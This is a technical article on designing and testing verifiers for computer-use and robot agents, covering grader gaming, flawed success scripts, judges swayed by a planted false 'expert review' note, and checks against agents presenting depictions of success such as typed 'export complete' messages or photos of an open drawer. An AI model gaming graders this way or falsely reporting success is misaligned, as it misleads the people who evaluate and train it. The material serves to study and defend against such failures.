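A secure record doesn't help if the check measures the wrong thing. NIST calls it "grader gaming" when a model exploits a gap or misspecification in automated scoring to get a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. NIST judges whether a measurement is valid only by the evaluator's intent, and treats whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better as a separate question. So a developer who finds a loophole can discard the affected scores without showing that the agent meant to cheat.

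### The right name with the wrong contents

A state check is also a proxy for what the user wants. In one OSWorld task from Suh and colleagues, the agent had to copy network speeds from a web page into a file. The agent's script measured the speeds with a command-line tool instead. The benchmark passed the attempt because it only checked that the file contained the names of the three measurements. A judge comparing the file with the web page would have caught this.

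Checks on complex documents leave similar gaps. In one *OpenComputer* task, an agent must arrange a short piano piece for four instruments, using specified notes for the viola and cello, and then export the score to a second file. The published checks test whether the score has at least 52 notes, the correct total, but not whether the pitches are right, so a score with wrong pitches could pass. They also test whether the exported file exists and has four parts, but a file exported before the score was finished could pass too. The published list is only representative, and other checks may cover the pitches.

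The reverse error comes from checks that demand one particular route or result. The instruction for the sales chart doesn't specify a file name, so a check that requires "March sales chart.pdf" would reject valid work. A developer can expose both kinds of error by preparing a few files by hand and running the check on them:

- the correct chart under an unexpected name
- the correct chart made with the print command instead of the export command
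- the February chart under the name "March"
- an empty PDF
- a correct PDF that was already in the folder before the attempt

The check should accept the first two and reject the rest.

Some requirements are about appearance, even when the file is fully readable. *OpenComputer* gives the example of a diagram whose file may list an arrow and two boxes without making it clear whether the arrow visibly connects them. The team found 17 tasks with requirements like this and left them out of the benchmark. A developer who can't leave such tasks out can show a VLM the finished diagram to check the connection and use programs to check the other requirements.

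### When the judge finds the evidence and ignores it

A judge with tools can read the right fact and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges the agent's full trajectory and tools for running code, querying databases and reading files. Each judge examined every attempt three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then repeated this with an added note, which falsely said that a domain expert had reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite conclusion.

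The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the five datasets came from AJ-Bench and covered file tasks, database tasks and claims checked on the web. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. The note overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on every dataset, and 40% of them in the worst case. Across all five datasets, it overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts. In one database task, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows, but deferred to the expert and failed the attempt.

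Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts into three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates much as before and reaches the correct conclusion, then reverses it to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invents evidence or an extra requirement that supports the note.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge searches less and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the overturned verdicts for one Claude judge and 75% for the other. The two open models had a more even mix. Three language models sorted the verdicts by majority vote. One of them, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

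Two other results make the finding less alarming for someone worried about false successes. On four of the five datasets, a false note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one claiming success. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, the note claiming success overturned more. The note also had about half as much effect when it appeared as a message from the agent in the middle of the trajectory, where an agent's own claims would normally be.

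Telling Sonnet not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the rate at which it overturned correct verdicts from 18% to 5%. But the note was right whenever the judge's first verdict was wrong, and the instruction also cut the share of these errors that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, though the loss may be smaller than it appears. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, and in most of the others Sonnet may have simply deferred to a note that happened to be right.

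The simplest precaution is to leave earlier verdicts and reviewers' comments out of the judge's prompt, as Suh and colleagues did for the judge with file access. Where the deciding fact is a number or a yes-or-no value, the judge can also just record it, for example that 200 of 200 rows arrived, and a program can turn that record into a verdict. This should prevent over-trust, which happens between the finding and the verdict, but not invented evidence. Brown and colleagues didn't test this approach, but they did require the judge to cite a specific piece of evidence for each requirement, which only reduced the rate from 18% to 16%.

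### When there is no state to read

Sometimes the state existed but is gone by the time the judge looks. Suh and colleagues give the example of an instruction to move a file back to where it used to be, when nothing on the machine shows where that was. Recording the state before the attempt solves this. In their system, a VLM decides from the instruction alone, once for the whole task, whether the judge with file access can check it. A developer would do better to decide this for each requirement, so that one missing fact doesn't prevent the judge from reading the others.

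The developer usually can't query the state of a live website, because somebody else controls it. In the flight case, the next best evidence would be the airline's own list of bookings, opened by the evaluator in a separate session. For training and testing, the developer can run a copy of the site and read its database directly. It's best to host that copy privately and keep it at one version. In a newer edition of OSWorld, 39 tasks relied on web applications hosted by the benchmark's creators, who replaced them with a newer version at the same address while Suh and colleagues were running their experiments.

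A simulator can report exactly how far a drawer is open, but getting the same measurement from a real drawer requires attaching a sensor. A switch on the drawer or a scale under a box may be worth installing for a task that a robot will repeat thousands of times. But if a robot receives a new instruction every hour, nobody can install sensors for every possible goal, so the judge has to work mainly from camera images.

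## Build the check when the judge has only images

When nobody can read the goal state directly, the judge has to infer it from pictures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* presents the best-documented design for this, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges web agents from their screenshots, actions and final answers.

### How the Universal Verifier works

A language model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the attempt. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the criteria in one call, with the attempt in view, and tended to choose lenient criteria that the agent could meet. It also added requirements that the user hadn't asked for. For a task to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite, then songs by the performers on Spotify, an early version required ticket prices and web links, and so failed a good attempt. The current criteria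 must be independent of one another, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one early mistake. The team estimates informally that better criteria produced about half of the verifier's gains in agreement with people.

The verifier then uses a model to score how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. It keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion and breaks ties in favor of the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. A model examines each selected screenshot and writes down the evidence it contains. In one typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, ten screenshots remained after selection, and the whole process took 65 model calls. Of these calls, 47 scored relevance, which a smaller model can do in parallel.

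The verifier scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's written record alone and once with the screenshots. A model that has the screenshots from the start may find support in them for a claim the agent made without any basis. If the two sets of scores differ, the claim needs a closer look. When the agent's words and the screenshots conflict, the verifier relies on the screenshots. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%.

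A claim also fails if no screenshot supports it, however plausible it sounds. One agent listed the services at several UPS pickup points. A human annotator first gave credit because the services sounded normal for UPS, then found that none appeared in the screenshots. The false payment confirmation in the flight case should fail under the same rule. The rule allows some conclusions from absence. For example, an agent may report that a business has no online booking if none of the pages it visited offers any.

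A separate pass looks for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate, such as adding a car part to the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping times. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It also gives a process score, but that score can be perfect even if a login wall stopped the agent, so someone who needs to know whether the task succeeded should use only the final decision.

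### How well it works, and how much is due to the model

The Microsoft team compared it with two older judges. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the final answer in one call. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the action history, but not the final answer. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR) for the final outcome.

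| Judge and model | FPR, in-house | FNR, in-house | FPR, Browserbase | FNR, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failures than the others, but it rejects almost a third of real successes. When successes are rare, even its low false positive rate means that failures make up a large share of the attempts it accepts. The published rates imply that the Browserbase set had about 17 successes and 89 failures. The verifier would have accepted about 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. For the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, the same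 calculation gives nearly four fifths.

The figure of 0.01 is probably optimistic. The team developed the verifier by measuring each new version against the labels in the in-house set, which had only about 59 failures. The Browserbase comparison has a different bias, because it uses labels that annotators revised after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and those revisions also made the other judges look worse. Against the original labels, the verifier's false positive rate was 0.05, so the low rate doesn't depend on annotators deferring to the verifier, but its false negative rate was much higher.

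A stronger model alone greatly reduced the older judges' false positives. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate on the in-house set from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised its false negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44. Because overall agreement with people improved only modestly, the team concludes that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

Their own tests support a weaker conclusion. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failures and rejected 12% of successes on the in-house set. Both error rates are lower than the WebVoyager judge's with the same model, so the design does help. But the false positive rate fell to near zero only when the team used a stronger model. A developer who wants a cheap judge for millions of training attempts can't assume that the rate will stay near zero with a different model.

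The verdicts also vary between runs. With identical prompts, agreement with people (κ) ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, largely because the model wrote different criteria each time. The verifier can repeat its scoring steps and take a majority vote, but this doesn't remove variation in the criteria. A developer who compares many attempts at one task should write the criteria once and use them for every attempt.

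### Checking the source of the picture

The Universal Verifier checks the agent's claims against the screenshots and treats the screenshots as true. This is a good defense against false reports. But if the screen shows an unsaved document, an outdated page or a picture of the desired result, relying on the screenshots could produce the wrong verdict. In the notation used earlier, the design improves R, the judge's reading of the observation, but does not change f, which determines what reaches the judge.

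Liveness detection suggests four further checks. Text removal has the loosest parallel in liveness detection. It resembles NIST's zoomed-in test, in which the testers removed an incidental clue and measured again.

| Check | Liveness counterpart | What it should catch | Main cost | How it can fail | Status for task judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second view or depth reading | Motion and depth methods | Flat pictures, and a hand hovering in front of an object | A second camera or a depth sensor | Something blocks one view, or the fake is solid | Proposal, with related results from robot scenes |
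| Remove text and score again | NIST's zoomed-in test | Labels and written claims in the picture | Image editing and two or more extra verdicts | The task itself depends on text | In use for rewards on drawings; measured on general image questions |
| Locate the evidence and name its surface | Texture and edge clues | Photos, screens and notes in the scene | Two or three extra calls per criterion | The picture fills the whole view | Proposal |
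| Unpredictable follow-up | Challenge-response | Anything that only looks right from where the judge stands | Time, and changes to the state | The follow-up damages or completes the work | Tested on computer tasks; proposal for robots |

### A second view or a depth reading

A flat photo of an open drawer may look right from one position, but it changes in the wrong way when the camera moves. Suppose that two cameras face the same way, a distance b apart, and that their focal length is F pixels. A point at distance Z appears F·b/Z pixels further to one side in one image than in the other. For two points, one at distance Z and one a further d behind it, the shifts differ by

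F·b/Z − F·b/(Z + d) = F·b·d / [Z(Z + d)].

If two cameras with a focal length of 600 pixels are 35 centimeters apart, and a drawer front one meter away stands 20 centimeters out from its cabinet, the drawer front shifts 35 pixels more than the cabinet between the two images. If the cameras instead see a photo of the drawer held parallel to them, the drawer and cabinet are the same distance away, so they shift by the same amount.

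Turning a camera in place doesn't help, because b = 0 makes the difference in the formula zero even for a real drawer. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedBrain*, use a rule of this kind in a robot's memory of the objects it has seen. Two sightings count as independent only if the robot made them from positions at least 0.35 meters apart, so turning on the spot doesn't count. They don't measure what this rule contributes, but 0.35 meters is a reasonable starting point for cameras about a meter from the object.

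In robot scenes from *Seeing Across Views* (2025), extra camera views raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions about distance by 18.9 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 10.4. Stronger models tended to gain more, so a small judge might gain little. The questions were about scenes in general and didn't ask whether a robot had finished its task. A judge can also fail to use the extra evidence, as when it accepted the false success with the grapes despite having all three camera views.

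The rule for combining views matters too. *Grounded World Model* (2026) scores a robot's possible next moves from two cameras and averages the scores. Averaging corrected the weaker camera's mistake in choosing an object and kept all of the better camera's correct choices. It works well when errors come from an awkward angle, but it works poorly against a picture of success. If a photo scores 0.95 from one camera and the scene scores 0.30 from the other, the average is about 0.63, which passes a cutoff of 0.5. Taking the lower score rejects the photo, but it also rejects a real success whenever something blocks one camera. A better rule would be to treat a large disagreement as unresolved and take a third view.

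A depth camera measures the distances directly, which is how PointVLA avoided the photo of detergent. It could also show that the toy is being held above the towel. But depth cameras often misread glass and shiny metal. None of these methods helps with a computer screen, which is flat whether the result is real or not.

### Removing text and scoring again

If a judge accepts an attempt only while certain words are visible, the words may be doing the work. Lu and colleagues turned their finding that a text's meaning matters more than its appearance into a defense, which works in four steps:

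1. The VLM lists the text in the picture and selects the pieces that could influence its answer, and a text detector finds their positions.
2. A program replaces each piece with a word unrelated to both the question and the picture.
3. The program makes a second version of the picture with different replacement words.
4. The VLM answers the question for both versions. If the two answers agree, that answer stands. If they differ, the VLM's original answer stands.

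Across four VLMs, this corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by misleading text and introduced errors in only 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been correct. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the altered images rose from 72.7% to 85.8%. Only asking the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text before answering corrected 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and made 2.3% to 13.0% of the correct answers wrong. A warning in the judge's prompt is therefore a weak substitute for editing the image.

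Deleting the text protected the three open models about as well as replacing it, but lowered scores far more on ordinary questions that required reading, such as the name on a sign. With replacement, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score on those questions, compared with about 40% when Lu and colleagues used one edited picture and skipped the comparison.

The comparison would probably protect a yes-or-no judge less well. If the question is what name appears on a street sign, two replacement words tend to produce two different wrong answers, so the original answer stands. If the question is whether a program saved a file, replacing the word "saved" may produce "no" both times, and the matching answers then overturn a correct verdict. The comparison can also keep a wrong verdict, because the original stands whenever the answers for the edited versions disagree, even if a false message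 produced it.

A judge should therefore treat any change in its verdict as a sign that the verdict depends on text, and then find out where the text came from. On a computer, a program can use the keystroke log to cover every string the agent typed and leave the rest of the screen readable. An application's own status message then still counts, but a note in which the agent typed "export complete" doesn't. This would fail if the task was to type something, and it would miss text that the agent pasted or generated with a script, unless the log includes that text too.

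Developers such as Rodriguez and colleagues have built text removal into rewards for drawings written as SVG code. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter rule that denies the appearance reward to any drawing containing a text command. With text removal, the model gains nothing by writing text, but the stricter rule also gives it a reason to stop. Both rules need the drawing's code, where text is explicitly tagged. A judge that has only a camera image must first find the text, and may miss some of it.

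### Asking where the evidence is

A verdict of "the drawer is open" doesn't show whether the judge based it on the cabinet or on a tablet in front of the cabinet. Designers can require the judge to name the frame and draw a box around the evidence for each criterion. The Universal Verifier already selects frames for each criterion, but it doesn't test what kind of object or surface the evidence is on.

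A separate VLM call can then identify what is in the box: a physical object, a printed picture, a screen, a reflection or writing. On a computer, it can identify the application and whether the window shows the document itself, an image of it or a message about it. This call shouldn't include the goal, for the same reason Suh and colleagues hid the task from the model that described their screenshots. A program then compares the answer with what the task allows. For example, an open drawer has to be a physical object, but a printed picture is acceptable if the task was to hang a poster.

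To test whether the judge relied on the evidence in the box it chose, the developer can cover the box and ask for the verdict again. If the judge still accepts the attempt, there may be more evidence elsewhere, or it may have chosen the box after reaching its verdict. The developer can ask for the remaining evidence and repeat the test until the verdict changes or the judge can't identify any more.

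The augmented reality experiment gives some reason for optimism, since Gemini recognized virtual objects much more often when the prompt asked about them directly. But Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* that words in an image can sway VLMs asked whether it is authentic, so it makes sense to cover any text before asking about the surface. If a photo fills the whole view, the developer needs a second camera or a follow-up.

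### A follow-up that only the real result would pass

A follow-up changes the situation in a way that affects the goal state and its depiction differently:

- **Saved document:** close the program, reopen the file from its folder, and look for the last edit.
- **Online order:** log in from a clean browser session and open the order history.
- **Grasped object:** turn the robot's wrist by a random angle and check that the object turns with it.
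- **Open drawer:** push the drawer in by a few centimeters and check that its front moves relative to the cabinet.

The hovering hand would fail the wrist test, because the object would stay on the table. Pushing a photo of a drawer would move the drawer and the cabinet together. The judge still needs only images, because the evaluator can operate the computer through its screen or the robot through its normal controls.

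Researchers have tested this idea on computer tasks. *ProRe* (2025) sends separate agents to explore the environment as soon as the policy finishes, on the reasoning that checking a result is usually simpler than producing it. *VeriCUA* divides the work between a judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a probe, which runs the checks on the live screen. The judge marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved and sends only the unresolved ones to the probe, at most twice.

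The table shows how often, in percent, judges based on the same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, agreed with the benchmarks' own scripts. The first row shows the best result on each benchmark from three judges that read only screenshots.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 71.5 | 73.0 | 57.8 |
| With follow-ups, untrained | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
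| With follow-ups, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

Follow-ups alone added 0.5 to 3.7 points. Replacing the untrained judge with GPT-5.4 didn't raise the average across the three benchmarks, which stayed between 68% and 70%. Training the small model raised it to 74%. Part of the difficulty is choosing a useful check. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a full slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, but the trained judge looked for a single slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

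These agreement rates count accepted failures and rejected successes together as disagreements. They also come from ordinary attempts, so they don't show how many deliberate or learned depictions of success the follow-ups would catch. The gain on the web tasks was small, and even the trained judge disagreed with the scripts on more than a third of them.

*Interactive Reward Agent* combines follow-ups on the screen with direct reading of files and settings. It was right on 86.9% of 321 attempts, although a judge could normally see the outcome on the visible screen in only 40 of the 321. But its rule for success is too generous for a grounding check. It accepts an attempt if more than 80% of the conditions hold, so a task with six conditions can pass with one unmet, even if the unmet condition is that the file exists.

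### When to run the follow-up

*VeriCUA* trains its judge with higher rewards for correct verdicts reached without a probe, which saves time, and larger penalties for wrong ones, which discourages carelessness. But the judge asks for a probe only when it is unsure, and a good depiction of success can make it sure. A developer worried about depictions should therefore require a probe before accepting an attempt, however confident the judge is. Rejected attempts don't need one because they can't become false successes. On the Browserbase set, the Universal Verifier accepted about 19 of 106 attempts, and only those would have needed a probe.

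Checking just a random sample of the accepted attempts saves less than it seems to. Suppose that the judge accepts every depiction, that follow-ups cover a share q of accepted attempts, and that each follow-up catches a depiction with probability d. A depiction then earns an average reward of 1 − qd. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the depiction pays less only when

q > (1 − p)/d.

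For a robot that succeeds on one attempt in ten, q has to exceed 0.9 even if the follow-up catches every depiction. A lower q could work if the developer penalized the depictions it catches, but the penalty would also fall on any real success that the follow-up wrongly rejected.

The evaluator should choose the follow-up after the policy has stopped, and vary it. If the follow-up is always the same wrist turn, the policy could learn to wedge the object against something that moves with the wrist. A computer-use agent can't respond in real time once it has lost access, but it might have left a script running or an altered page in the browser. Running the follow-up in a clean session on another machine avoids both problems.

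Follow-ups can also change the result. Pushing a stack of blocks may knock it over, and reopening a program may save work the agent left unsaved. *VeriCUA* records the true outcome before the probe begins and tells the probe not to complete or repair the task. *Interactive Reward Agent* runs the benchmark's script after its judge has finished, so if the judge accidentally completes the work, the script counts the attempt as a success and the judge as correct. The evaluator should save the original images and, where possible, work on a copy.

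A follow-up may also fail for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a website that doesn't load or a gripper that slips. Active face checks had a similar problem with real users. If the evaluator can't complete a follow-up, it should try a different one before rejecting the attempt.

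## Measure the check: test sets, error rates and sample sizes

An ordinary collection of attempts can't show whether a grounding check works, because most of the failures in it contain nothing that resembles success. A judge could reject all of those failures and still accept every photo of an open drawer. Developers have to add depictions of success to the test set, in both successful and failed attempts.

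### Vary the goal and the depiction separately

One way to do this is to cross two factors: whether the goal state holds and whether a depiction of it is present. This design is a proposal, and the benchmarks discussed below vary only whether the goal state holds.

Suppose the task is to open a drawer. A tablet stands beside the drawer in view of the camera and shows either a photo of the open drawer or a blank screen. These are the correct verdicts:

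| | Tablet blank | Tablet shows an open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | accept | accept |
| Drawer closed | reject | reject |

A sound judge's verdicts depend only on the drawer, not on the tablet. A similar test on a computer could vary whether the document is saved and whether a note on the screen reads "export complete" or something neutral.

Clips with both an open drawer and a photo of one belong in the test set, even though the photo there is harmless, because only they can reveal a judge that rejects anything containing a picture. The acceptance rates below are invented to illustrate the patterns.

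| Judge | Open, blank | Open, photo | Closed, blank | Closed, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 95% | 3% | 3% |
| Credits the photo | 95% | 97% | 3% | 60% |
| Rejects anything with a picture | 95% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The last judge accepts the fewest false successes, but it would be useless in a lab with a poster on the wall.

The blank tablet also matters because, if the testers removed the tablet altogether, a change in the verdict could come from the tablet blocking part of the view.

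A judge can also score well by recognizing traces of how researchers staged the failures, as Navasardyan and colleagues warn. The testers can prevent most of this by adding the opposite instruction, "close the drawer", and a third screen that shows a closed drawer. Two drawer positions and three screens make six clips, and pairing each clip with both instructions makes twelve test items. Every clip is then a success under one instruction and a failure under the other, so a trace in the clip doesn't reveal the right answer.

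Because the clips differ only in what the tablet shows, the developer can compare verdicts pair by pair. If the photo has no effect, verdicts should change about equally often in each direction. Suppose that in 60 pairs with a closed drawer, the photo turns eight rejections into acceptances and one acceptance into a rejection. If the photo had no effect, the probability of a split at least that uneven among nine changes would be 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹, or about 4%. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Navasardyan and colleagues used to check whether cropping the images helped. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time.

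### Paired recordings of computer tasks

The closest existing design is for computer tasks. For *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out both. Each recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other. In one failure, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then recolored and exported it as requested.

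The team started with 425 pairs, or 850 recordings. After review, 523 successes and 850 failures remained, with a median length of 121 steps. The work took more than 6,000 hours, about seven per recording.

The swap removes most irrelevant clues. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, labeled 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched it. The evidence was also spread over time. A judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot reached a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

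The table shows error rates on the 528 hardest items, calculated from the published accuracies. Judges with tools could search the recording for evidence, while the others received a fixed set of screenshots.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 80.9% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 77.7% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
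| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 77.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.0% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 68.6% | 19.3% | 43.6% |

Gemini and Qwen have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen accepted nearly four times as many failures. That difference matters to someone choosing a judge to filter training data, and balanced accuracy doesn't show it.

These rates are higher than they would be on randomly selected items. Lù and colleagues had three other models each judge every item eight times, and called an item hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. An item with a wrong label would also tend to be called hard, because good judges would disagree with the label. Reviewers checked the labels, but the team didn't measure how often independent annotators agreed.

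AgentHorizon tests whether a judge detects that the goal wasn't met, but not whether a depiction of the goal changes the verdict, since the testers never added or removed one. Its recordings could still supply half of a two-factor test if somebody added a false note or message to copies of them.

### Labels from state checks

A test also needs true labels, and state checks are the cheapest way to get them. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) compared VLMs' verdicts with the results of three benchmarks' official scripts. It used the same five VLMs as the pair's earlier study of macOS tasks, all from 2024 or before, and again gave them only the instruction and the final screenshot. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 91% on macOSWorld, from 66% to 75% on Windows Agent Arena, and from 68% to 79% on OSWorld.

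They don't report false positive or false negative rates, so these figures could hide the same problem as RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy.

The scripts are sometimes wrong too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken, for example because a search engine demanded a CAPTCHA. On OSWorld, 17.5% of the reviewed failures were wrong, so some of the VLMs' apparent errors there may be script errors. The review covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how often these scripts accept failed attempts.

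*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checks in robot simulators. A language model compared each task's instruction with the code of its success check, then built situations in the simulator where the two might disagree. A separate VLM looked at pictures of each situation without seeing the code. Across 142 tasks, the audit found 61 defects, of which 40 credited unfinished work and 21 rejected finished work.

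One task was to place an object on a stand. The state check counted a command to open the gripper as a release, so it passed an attempt in which the gripper still held a computer mouse 21 centimeters above the stand. Another check rejected a correctly placed stapler because it was turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction didn't mention an angle.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checks and scored the same robot attempts again. Up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed. The policies' rankings stayed the same, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot. One policy's success rate at clicking a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it.

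These errors went unnoticed partly because a scripted expert that passes a check shows only that the check accepts one good attempt. Tests like the hand-made files for the sales chart would help. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared a retail benchmark's verdicts with human judgments on 112 tasks and found eight wrong rejections and three wrong acceptances. Another useful test is an agent that does nothing, which can pass if the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

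### Labels from people

People can recognize valid solutions that a script would miss, but they disagree with one another. Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), corrects their observed agreement pₒ for the agreement pₑ expected by chance. If one rater accepts a share a of the attempts and the other accepts a share b, then

pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Kappa can measure how well a learned judge agrees with a human if the judge is treated as one of the two raters. Guo and colleagues labelled 40 robot attempts by hand, and the VLM agreed with the human label on 25 of them, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.625. The VLM accepted 23 attempts and the human accepted 22, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.575 × 0.55 + 0.425 × 0.45 = 0.5075. Kappa is therefore only 0.24.

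Kappa depends on how often attempts succeed, so values from different test sets aren't directly comparable. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's attempts, with a kappa of 0.86. They agreed on fewer of another agent's attempts (97.7%), but kappa was higher (0.88). Solving the formula for pₑ gives chance agreement of about 90% for the first agent and 81% for the second. If both annotators accepted about the same share of attempts, that share was about 5% for the first agent and 11% for the second. When almost every attempt fails, two annotators can agree on nearly all of them even if they disagree about which ones succeeded.

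Agreement is often lower than this. Annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), and on 89.3% in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), with a kappa of 0.78. The first team settled disagreements by discussion and the second by majority vote. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the human labels. The team concludes that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is a fair reading, although, as with WindowsWorld, the people and the judge could share some errors.

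Raters may also have different standards. The same team reviewed 30 attempts that experts had labelled as successes for *AGENTREWARDBENCH* and rejected eight of them (27%) by their own standard. They call this a false positive rate, but calculating one would also require the number of failures the experts had correctly rejected.

The two-factor test avoids most of these problems because the testers open or close the drawer themselves and write down which they did. At least two people should independently label each attempt by a real policy, without seeing the judge's verdict, and should inspect the drawer or file where possible.

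### Why agreement between models isn't enough

It would be much cheaper to accept whatever several models agree on. The trouble is that models make some of the same mistakes, and CUAAudit's figures allow a rough estimate of how many. On OSWorld, GPT-4o disagreed with the script on 23% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 21%. Their kappa with each other was 0.71. If each accepted about half of the attempts, they gave different verdicts on about 14.5%. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share on which both were wrong is

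(0.23 + 0.21 − 0.145) / 2 ≈ 0.15.

If the two models' errors had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 5% of tasks. In some of the other 10%, the models may have been right and the script wrong, so these tasks are a good place to look for faulty scripts. In the rest, both models were wrong, and a vote between them would have produced wrong labels.

Models from the same developer can be even more alike. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked several models to find the step at which an agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with the rest, and the four main judges behaved like two groups with different biases. Finding the faulty step is harder than judging whether the attempt succeeded, but both tasks call for comparing models from different families and having people label a sample of the cases on which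 all the models agree.

### How many trials

Suppose a developer tests a judge on five types of depiction: a printed photo, a tablet, a written note, a miniature model and a hand in front of the object. Each appears in 60 failed attempts, and the judge accepts 3 of the 300. The overall false positive rate is 1%, but if all three accepted attempts used the tablet, the rate for tablets is 3 in 60, or 5%.

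Both figures are uncertain. If a judge accepts a share p̂ of n attempts, the Wilson interval for the true rate runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 in 60 this gives 1.7% to 13.7%. For 3 in 300 it gives 0.3% to 2.9%, a range that doesn't even include the best estimate for tablets.

The three acceptances could have fallen in one type by chance. If all types were equally likely to fool the judge, this would happen about 1 time in 25, since the second and third acceptances would each have a one-in-five chance of matching the first. Choosing the worst of five results also tends to exaggerate the rate, so the developer should run a new set of tablet trials before reporting it as a finding.

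A result of zero errors also has an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of no acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a judge makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n = 60, p is 4.9%, and for n = 300 it is 1.0%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is close to 3, so p ≈ 3/n. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among the 24 failures they reviewed from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, but by the exact formula up to 11.7% of such verdicts could be wrong.

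With no acceptances in 300 trials, the upper limit on the acceptance rate averaged over the five types is about 1%. Each type has only 60 trials, so the upper limit for any one type is about 5%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty photos of the same drawer from nearly the same angle are closer to one trial than to sixty. If the developer films m clips in each scene and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a scene, n clips are worth roughly

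n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

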